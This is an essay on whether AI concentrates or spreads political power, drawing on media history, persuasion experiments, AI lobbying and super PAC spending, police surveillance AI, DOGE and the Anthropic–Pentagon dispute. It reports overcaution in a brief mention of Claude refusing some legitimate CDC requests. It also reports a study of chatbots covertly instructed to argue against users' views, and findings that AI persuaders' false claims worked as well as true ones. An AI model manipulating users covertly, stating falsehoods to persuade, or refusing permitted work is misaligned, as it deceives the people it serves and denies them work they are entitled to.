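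The new ideas changed laws as well as opinions. Cities with more competition that printed more Protestant works were more likely to pass laws that reformed the church, extended help for the poor and set up public schools. The pressure for these laws came mainly from lesser merchants and members of craft guilds, whom a few rich families had shut out of city government. Only about 30% of people could read, even in cities, so sermons and conversation must have spread much of the new thinking. Competition made the most difference in cities under a feudal lord, where citizens had the fewest other ways to be heard. In many Protestant territories, the prince also gained power by taking over the authority that the Catholic Church had lost.

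The printers who spread Luther's ideas competed with other printers and didn't depend on the council for work. The market for AI models also has several strong competitors, which is encouraging by this comparison. But if the leading AI companies all want government contracts, they might all behave like the official printer even while competing with each other. Open-weight models may be more like the independent printers, since a developer can run one without permission from the government or the company that made it.

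### Newcomers and populists online

A new candidate's main problem is usually being unknown. Members of the US Congress who seek re-election win about 90% of the time, helped by staff, donors and news coverage. Social media seemed likely to make it cheaper for new candidates to become known.

*Social Media and Political Contributions* (Petrova, Sen and Yildirim, 2020) compares the donations that 1,834 politicians received just before and just after joining Twitter. All of them opened accounts between 2009 and 2014 and ran for Congress. Because a politician might join just as a campaign takes off, the study also compares states where many people used Twitter with states where few did. If Twitter itself was responsible, donations should have risen more in the states where more people used it.

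Joining Twitter increased donations over a whole campaign by 0.7–2% for politicians overall, and by 1–3.1% for those who had never won a seat in Congress. Experienced politicians gained almost nothing. The extra money came from people who had not given to the candidate before, and the candidates did not start spending more on advertising or get more news coverage at the same time. This suggests that Twitter helped because people learned from it that the candidate existed.

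For a newcomer who would have raised $100,000, that means another $1,000 to $3,100, which would pay for some leaflets but would not decide many elections. Petrova and colleagues also measured donations, not votes or laws. AI may help new candidates more than Twitter did, because it can also do the work of paid staff. But Twitter helped newcomers most because voters didn't know them, and using AI to write better policy papers won't necessarily make them better known.

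Mobile internet had larger effects on elections in Europe. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. In an average region, the share of people with access to 3G rose from 37% to 90%. This increase reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing. Populists who were in government also lost votes.

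It's hard to say whether this made representation more inclusive. Confidence fell most among rural people and those with less education and income, whom governments have often neglected, and voters punished governments that let them down. But turnout fell by two percentage points, and votes for an angry party don't show that public decisions later responded to its voters.

No one knows how much populists owe to false information, either. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test this. They cite a 2020 review of research on the internet and politics, by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, Maria Petrova and Ruben Enikolopov, which found plenty of evidence that false stories spread widely on social media but no systematic comparison of how common they were there and in traditional media. FREE Policy Briefs calls disinformation the likely cause of the populists' gains, but it also describes experiments in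 which fact-checking corrected people's beliefs without changing how they planned to vote. If voters support a party even when they know it has misled them, something other than the false claims must be attracting them.

### Comparing the technologies

| Technology | Who controlled it | Who gained | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in German-speaking cities (Dittmar and Seabold) | Private printers | Citizens shut out of city government | About 20% more Protestant printing for each extra firm |
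| Radio in the US, 1933–35 (Strömberg) | Mostly private stations | Counties with many listeners, including rural ones | 0.62% more relief money for each extra point of radio ownership |
| Radio in Germany, 1930 (Adena and colleagues) | Weimar government | The Nazis' opponents | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower |
| Radio in Germany, 1933 (Adena and colleagues) | Nazi government | The Nazis | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher |
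| Television in the US (Gentzkow) | Mostly private stations with federal licences | Unclear, perhaps sitting politicians | Turnout between presidential elections 2% lower per decade |
| Fox News, 1996–2000 (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | One private company | Republicans | Republican vote 0.4–0.7 points higher |
| Voting machines in Brazil (Fujiwara) | An electoral court | Less educated voters | Health care's share of state budgets 3.4 points higher |
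| Twitter in the US (Petrova and colleagues) | One private company | New candidates | Donations 1–3.1% higher |
| 3G internet in Europe (Guriev and colleagues) | Network operators and social media companies | Populist parties | Governing party's vote 4.7 points lower |

Radio appears three times in the table, and a different group benefited each time. It would be hard to argue from this that communication technologies always concentrate power or always spread it. Schneier and Sanders are right that a lot depends on the institutions around the technology.

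Outsiders tended to gain most where people had been most shut out. Printers made the most difference in cities under feudal lords, and voting machines in places with the most illiteracy. Twitter helped candidates who had never held a seat in Congress. In countries with uncensored internet, 3G changed opinions most where the government controlled newspapers and television. If AI follows the same pattern, it will do little for people who already write confidently to their representatives, and could most help those who can't follow a bill, fill in a form or pay for campaign staff.

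People shut out of political power gained from a new communication channel only if those in power did not also control it. In countries that censored the internet, people got 3G phones but learned nothing from them that changed their view of the government. A free chatbot could be just as widely available and still be of little use to the opposition if the government decided what it could say about politics.

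Wider access to a technology was also not enough to make representation more inclusive. Television reached more Americans than newspapers did, but it left many of them knowing less about their local candidates. The number of people using AI is therefore a poor measure of whether representation is becoming more inclusive. Better measures would be whether those users know more, vote more or get more of what they ask for.

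### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most of these studies compare places that had more of a technology with places that had less, so they can miss effects on a whole country. For example, if Franklin Roosevelt's "fireside chats" on the radio strengthened the president relative to Congress, Strömberg's method could not have detected it, because the change would not have affected how one county's relief money compared with another's. People who fear that AI will concentrate power mostly worry about changes at the top of the political system, so the lack of such a finding in the history of radio or printing is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

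AI will also be harder to study in this way because a company can release a new model in most of the world on the same day, whereas broadcasting stations and mobile networks spread from one region to the next over years. The content is harder to observe as well. Adena and colleagues could use records of radio programmes to find out what Germans had heard, but a researcher would need access to millions of private conversations to find out what a chatbot had told voters.

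That privacy could also make AI more useful for propaganda. Everyone within range of a Nazi radio transmitter heard the same broadcast, so a speech that won over one town put off another. A chatbot can give each person a different answer, so a government that controlled one could try to avoid that reaction by leaving out antisemitism for users who seemed likely to object to it.

A technology's early political effects may also be a poor guide to its later ones. More than sixty years passed between Gutenberg's first books and Luther's theses, and in the first years of printing almost all books were in Latin. Anyone judging the political effects of printing in 1500 would have missed the most important one, its role in the Reformation. AI is spreading much faster than printing did, but its largest political effects might still differ from those visible in 2026.

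The greatest difference between AI and printing, radio or television is that AI does work and makes decisions as well as carrying messages. A radio station could broadcast a minister's speech, but a person had to write it and other people had to carry out what it announced. AI can draft the speech and the law, read the letters that come back and decide who gets a benefit. The history of the media is a reasonable guide to what AI might do to campaigns, news and public debate, but a much weaker one to a government that uses AI in place of clerks, police officers or soldiers. Machines that replaced workers, such as threshing machines, may be a better comparison for that kind of government.

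The Nazi regime broadcast propaganda by radio because it needed people to vote for it, join the party and inform on their neighbours. Where listeners found the message repellent, fewer co-operated and the police deported fewer people. A government whose AI could read everyone's messages would rely less on informers, so it would have less need to persuade people to inform.

Brazil's voting machines come closest to what AI does, because they took over some of election officials' work. They checked each entry, warned voters about mistakes and counted the votes. But they applied the same fixed rules to everyone, and voters could see what the machine had recorded before confirming it. An AI system that refuses someone's disability claim may offer no such chance to correct a mistake. A system that points out errors in the form before the applicant submits it would be much more like the machines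 that helped Brazil's poorer voters.

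## Whether AI gives more political influence to those with more money

AI could add to the political influence of wealthy people and organisations in two ways. First, they might get more out of the technology than other users do, for example by running a more persuasive model or having it talk to more voters. Second, the companies that sell AI could spend money on elections and lobbying, as banks and oil companies do, which would matter even if chatbots never changed anyone's vote.

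### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns have long paid people to persuade voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI is more persuasive than humans. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

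The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw the responses it would have generated in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
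|---|---:|---:|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when the other side was making things up.

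In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some or all of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

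The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so ten minutes of conversation cost about £23. An AI can hold the same conversation for very little, which helps a small charity that could never have hired canvassers. But a large campaign could also replace its canvassers with AI and talk to far more people on the same budget. Hackenburg and colleagues think either effect is possible.

### What a bigger budget buys

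Campaigns with more money might be able to buy a more persuasive model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a side test in which two models argued with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, which campaigns can download, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary). Claude Sonnet 5, which campaigns can't download and must pay to build into their own software, moved it by 0.815. DeepSeek's model had about two-thirds of the effect, but both estimates are imprecise and the true gap could be much smaller.

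Neither model is small, so this does not show how persuasive a model running on an ordinary laptop would be. But if people respond to the number of claims, a small model should have much of the same effect, because it can also write 300 words faster than any debater. A rich campaign could still pay to train a model specifically for persuasion. Velez and colleagues note that such training can make a model more persuasive than instructions alone can.

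Richer campaigns probably gain more from being able to reach more voters than from having a better AI model. Suppose one campaign has $1 million, another has $10,000, and each must spend $5 on advertising to get one voter into a full conversation with its model. The richer campaign can hold 200,000 conversations and the poorer one 2,000. If one conversation in ten wins a vote, the richer campaign gains 20,000 votes and the poorer one 200. If the richer campaign's model is also 50% more persuasive, it gains 30,000 votes, which is 150 times as many as the poorer campaign instead of 100 times, so most of its advantage still comes from its advertising budget.

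A richer campaign would have a smaller advantage if it ran out of people to talk to. That could happen quickly in a single district, since few voters want to spend fifteen minutes debating a chatbot. If cheap models persuade nearly as well as expensive ones, giving every campaign access to the best model would do little to reduce the advantage, and limiting spending or giving campaigns free access to voters would do more.

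### When the chatbot's owner does the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that power could go to AI's suppliers even if every user had the same model, because the suppliers decide which positions the model argues for. A supplier might also try to influence its users without telling them.

Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a chatbot the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, and left that instruction in place for eight weeks. Everyone else kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

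The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was small but probably real, at about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The mentions were brief, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

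It is reassuring that a company that changed a chatbot's instructions to swing an election would gain little and annoy its customers. But this method is fairly crude, and the company could probably achieve more by training the model differently. The best opportunity would come from users who raise politics themselves, though they are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation. If there were 100 million conversations a week, that would still be 10,000 requests for advice a week.

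### Twenty thousand comments

It may be easier to persuade officials that the public agrees with you than to persuade the public. In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles considered rules to move homes from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It received more than 20,000 comments against the rules and rejected them 7 to 5. Its spokesperson told Canary Media that the number of comments was unusually high.

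The Los Angeles Times later found from public records that the comments had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots advocacy". Agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it (CleanTechnica, 2026). Campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. State legislators made a similar request in March 2026, and Senator Ben Allen said Californians deserved to know who was behind the comments and whose interests they served (CleanTechnica, 2026).

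Three denials show that some comments were false, but not how many. Real people may have agreed to send letters that the software drafted for them. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any votes, though the decision would have gone the other way if two board members had switched sides.

Wealthy interests could benefit even if officials learn to ignore mass comments, because a lobbyist who can get a meeting with board members doesn't depend on letters.

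### What OpenAI asked for

The AI companies themselves also want things from government. The public record partly supports Sanders's earlier claim that the Trump administration took up OpenAI's request to halt state AI laws.

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in a March 2025 submission. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In its AI Action Plan, published later that month, the administration made a weaker proposal that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI funding. Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) describes President Trump and congressional leaders trying again in June 2026 to pass a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

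OpenAI's request reappeared in federal proposals, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was the reason. Trump had already revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, two months before OpenAI's submission, and other companies and investors also wanted fewer state rules. A request that the administration first opposed and then granted would be better evidence of influence.

### Two rival networks

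A month after the Senate vote, some of the industry's backers started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override the states'. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from official filings, lists the network's main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

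Its backers say they want to stop the United States from losing to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Its leaders wrote in a statement quoted by NOTUS that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery". Demand Progress, a campaign group, says the aim is to kill safeguards.

A few months later, a rival network called Public First began supporting candidates who want stricter rules. Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $23.3 million spent on 14 races up to late October. The network's listed donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several of the company's employees. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to the network's parent, a non-profit called Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) says this money may be used only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. The company wants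 governments to have the power to check companies' safety claims and, if necessary, block a dangerous model.

Some critics think Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. Others object that Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this secrecy becomes a problem when the group passes money to super PACs, which must name theirs. The condition on Anthropic's gift only partly addresses this, because if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, other people's donations that would have funded that work can go to campaign advertising.

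Leading the Future has a similar non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors either. By April 2026 the network had announced raising more than $140 million together with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). White's tracker can trace only about $81 million of fundraising by the super PACs.

### The fight over Alex Bores

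More than a third of the two networks' spending went to one Democratic congressional primary in New York City. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from filings that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of this opposing him, and Public First spent the rest supporting him.

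Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher even though Bores's side had spent more, so Leading the Future's spending alone does not explain his defeat. Fortune (2026) adds that Lasher was already the favourite and that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to support him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a winner who shared its views.

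The race may have been more useful as a warning to other legislators. The spending also had a downside for the industry because it made AI a more visible issue, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observes. Public First Action reported in June that it had raised $80 million, and its organisers told Axios that the increase came from a backlash against the other side's spending, though they had an interest in saying so.

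### Safe seats and contested ones

In April, AI super PACs had won nearly all the races they had spent money on, according to Shaw (2026) in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*. By November they looked much weaker. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either of the two AI super PAC networks lost, and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

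Public First called the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had backed some of the losing Republicans itself. Neither network can learn much from those defeats. Democrats won control of Congress that night, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

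There were few such tests. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge found that just 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Most of their autumn spending went to candidates who were almost certain to win.

Win rates are misleading when a group mostly backs favourites. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, and the two share a strategist. After the midterms, Fairshake said it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated those races by how close they had looked beforehand. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, close to what chance would produce. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

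A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to more candidates who are already likely to win. The rate would be evidence of the group's influence only if candidates it supported won more often than similar candidates it didn't support.

### What a donor gets from a safe seat

If the money doesn't change who wins, donors must expect to get something else for it. On a podcast accompanying The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that they may want a few friends in Congress, because stopping a law can be as valuable as passing one. Stopping a law also takes fewer people, since a committee chair can leave a bill off the agenda and 41 of the 100 senators can block most legislation. Members in safe seats are especially useful to donors because they tend to stay long enough to become chairs.

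Voters may not know that a candidate has an obligation to AI groups. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes advertisements that AI groups paid for in Texas and that never mentioned AI. A representative who wins with such help can vote for what the donors want without having defended it to voters.

Money can also affect which laws legislators propose. Suppose a group can afford to spend $8 million against each of five members of Congress. If one member sponsors a bill the group dislikes, that member will almost certainly be a target. If 50 sponsor it together, each has a one in ten chance of being targeted. Each potential sponsor therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the bill may never be introduced, even if most of them support it. Because the group would not have spent anything, neither its filings nor its win rate would reflect this influence.

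White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage came from this kind of fear, and that their losses have weakened it. The AI networks do not seem to have frightened many candidates. The Intercept describes general election candidates who competed to look stricter on AI than their opponents. But it is easier to make a campaign promise than to sponsor a bill, and a legislator who quietly dropped a bill would have no reason to announce it.

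CNBC (2026) reports that AI executives hoped their spending would influence the AI bills that Congress was already developing. The members they helped elect do not take office until January 2027. The most useful evidence will be what committees do with those bills, including which provisions they remove before any public vote.

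## Whether AI lets governments rule with fewer people

Every government needs officials, police and suppliers, and these people could refuse to help it. An AI-enabled coup would remove that check all at once, but AI could also weaken it gradually, as governments replace a few analysts, clerks or patrol officers at a time.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police bought facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats with almost three million government contracts. Security agencies had signed 28,023 of those contracts with AI companies. One city's police department ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

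When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were probably reacting to it.

It is harder to find out whether the AI then reduced protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a city has a protest too. They tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

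An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally add eight incidents would add six. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller. Police forces also chose how much AI to buy, so those that bought more may have differed in other ways the study could not measure. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

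A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, where officers might sympathise with a crowd. This is the most direct evidence that AI lets a government rule with fewer people. But departments may have hired less because the AI used up money for salaries, and a fall in hiring doesn't necessarily mean the whole force shrank.

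The companies gained too. Two years after winning a security contract that followed unrest, a company had released about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts awarded after protests in one city can therefore help fund tools that foreign governments later buy.

### From tracking people to interpreting what they say

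Police can use facial recognition to identify the people in a square, but not to learn what those people said to each other or whether they plan to come back. Governments have needed many people to find that out. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million.

Suppose a million people each make one ten-minute phone call a day. Listening to every call would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. If software transcribed the calls and a language model flagged one in 10,000 for review, two or three people could listen to the remaining 100. The model would sometimes flag a joke or a line from a film by mistake. A government that has to justify arrests in court would need staff to check for such mistakes, but one that only wanted to make people afraid to talk could ignore them.

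Two cases more recent than the facial recognition study, the Chinese office that compiled files on clergy and the Malian platform that monitors SIM cards, suggest that governments are already moving in this direction. But Anthropic's accounts describe only what people built with AI, so they don't establish whether protest fell as a result. Repeating the study for language models would also be difficult, because a police force that downloads an open-weight model may leave no purchase record.

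### Layers of officials and one lever

To illustrate Sanders's worry about automated bureaucracy, suppose a president wants a benefits agency to reject applicants from cities that voted for the other party. The order has to pass through the agency's head, lawyers, regional managers and thousands of clerks. A lawyer may call it illegal, a manager may ask for it in writing, and a clerk may tell a journalist. If an AI system decides the claims instead, one person can change its instructions, and the new instructions will apply to every claim that evening.

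Human officials sometimes carry out a president's orders quickly, however. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using the company's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, State Department staff were telling one another to cancel everything, and the nuclear regulator refused a request to use Claude the following day. The court later ruled that Trump's order was unlawful retaliation, but agencies had obeyed it within days.

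An order to remove a piece of software is easy to follow, and officials might have resisted an order to cut off disabled people's benefits. Still, the episode suggests that layers of officials protect people only when some of those officials are willing to object and can afford to lose their jobs.

### What DOGE did with AI

In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders gives the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as an example of the danger, because people involved in it said they wanted an "AI-first" approach to decisions. Trump set up DOGE in January 2025, and Elon Musk led it in practice. It cut contracts, grants and jobs across the government.

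One of DOGE's better documented uses of AI was at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the department could do without them. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts and badly overestimated what some were worth. The engineer said other people checked the list before the department cancelled anything.

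Some staff resisted DOGE. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left after a dispute over access to the government's payment systems, and 21 government technologists resigned together in February 2025. DOGE carried on without them. The courts delayed DOGE longer than the resignations did. A federal judge in Maryland restricted its access to Social Security records in March, but the Supreme Court restored that access in June while the case continued.

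It is still unclear how many cancelled contracts or lost jobs began with an AI's recommendation, and how often human reviewers overruled it. Without those figures, DOGE is weak evidence that AI can replace layers of officials. It is better evidence that a small team with the president's backing can bypass them by taking control of the government's computers and payments.

### Bribes, arbitrary decisions and records

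The officials who might stop an illegal order can also demand bribes, lose files or treat two identical applicants differently. Automation can remove some of these opportunities. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the government to randomise which areas first received payment cards linked to fingerprints. They reported in 2016 that the cards reduced the money that went missing from a rural jobs programme by about 41%. The cards were not AI, but they made people less dependent on a local official's honesty, as supporters of automation hope AI will. Brazil's voting machines similarly stopped officials from altering totals during the count.

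Automation can also move the opportunity for abuse from clerks to people higher up who control the software. They can cheat everyone who applies, rather than only the people who come to one office. Mistakes spread in the same way, as Australia's Robodebt scandal showed.

Better records could help courts and journalists catch both kinds of problem. The public knows how Kingsland's city manager wrote the data centre ordinance because ChatGPT saved the sessions, while a phone call to a lobbyist might have left no trace. A court could also have an agency rerun an AI's decision with only the applicant's name or address changed, which nobody can do as exactly with a clerk's decision. But this works only if the agency keeps the same version of the model and has to hand over its records. Even then, the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its answer.

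### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments that replace staff with AI come to depend on the companies that make it. Like staff, those companies can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

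In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a law that lets an agency collect public posts mattered less when nobody could read them all. If he is right, a government could keep a promise to use AI only lawfully and still conduct mass surveillance.

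The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February. He called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential and use an emergency production law to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

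Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and told every military contractor to stop doing business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. In a four-page memo justifying the designation for the Pentagon, Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the company had wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also complained in the memo that Anthropic's comments in the press were increasingly hostile.

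Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so it had no technical way to enforce its limits. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. The morning after the date on the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, but said the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

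Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), two of the three judges found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and they rejected the claim of retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing.

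This worry is reasonable even if Anthropic has no off switch, because training also affects what a model will refuse to do. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the worry applies to every company's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one company's.

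On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show that Congress had other threats in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

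### Whether a company's refusal is a check

Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate argument for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

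Anthropic's refusal gave it very little control, however. The company could withhold its own product but could not stop the Pentagon from using someone else's, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A refusal would concentrate power in a company if its model were far better than any rival's, or if the company could approve or reject individual operations. The phone calls Michael described would have come closer to that case-by-case control than a written limit both sides know in advance.

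Competition between AI companies makes a company's refusal less dangerous, but also makes it a weaker check than a refusal by officials. If an illegal order has to pass through five officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the government has replaced the officials with AI and can buy it from any of five companies, each also with a 20% chance of refusing, the order fails only if all five refuse. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. In practice, the government can replace officials too, and one refusal may encourage another. But even if each company is as likely to refuse as each official, the companies could still stop far fewer orders.

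Punishing a company for refusing a government demand makes later refusals less likely. Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's decision puts companies at risk of punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, likewise argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves all government contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

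Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, even though their employers compete with it. AI companies depend on their engineers, who can refuse to cooperate, as officials can. Governments and executives therefore have one more group to persuade, at least until AI does most of the engineers' work.

### Who sets the values of AI that governments buy

Most government purchases of AI will never lead to a lawsuit. California gives state employees an assistant called Poppy, and North Dakota's legislative staff use AI to help summarise bills. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, worry that a model's assumptions could influence thousands of small decisions made with tools like these without anyone noticing. A few engineers at a few companies largely determine those assumptions.

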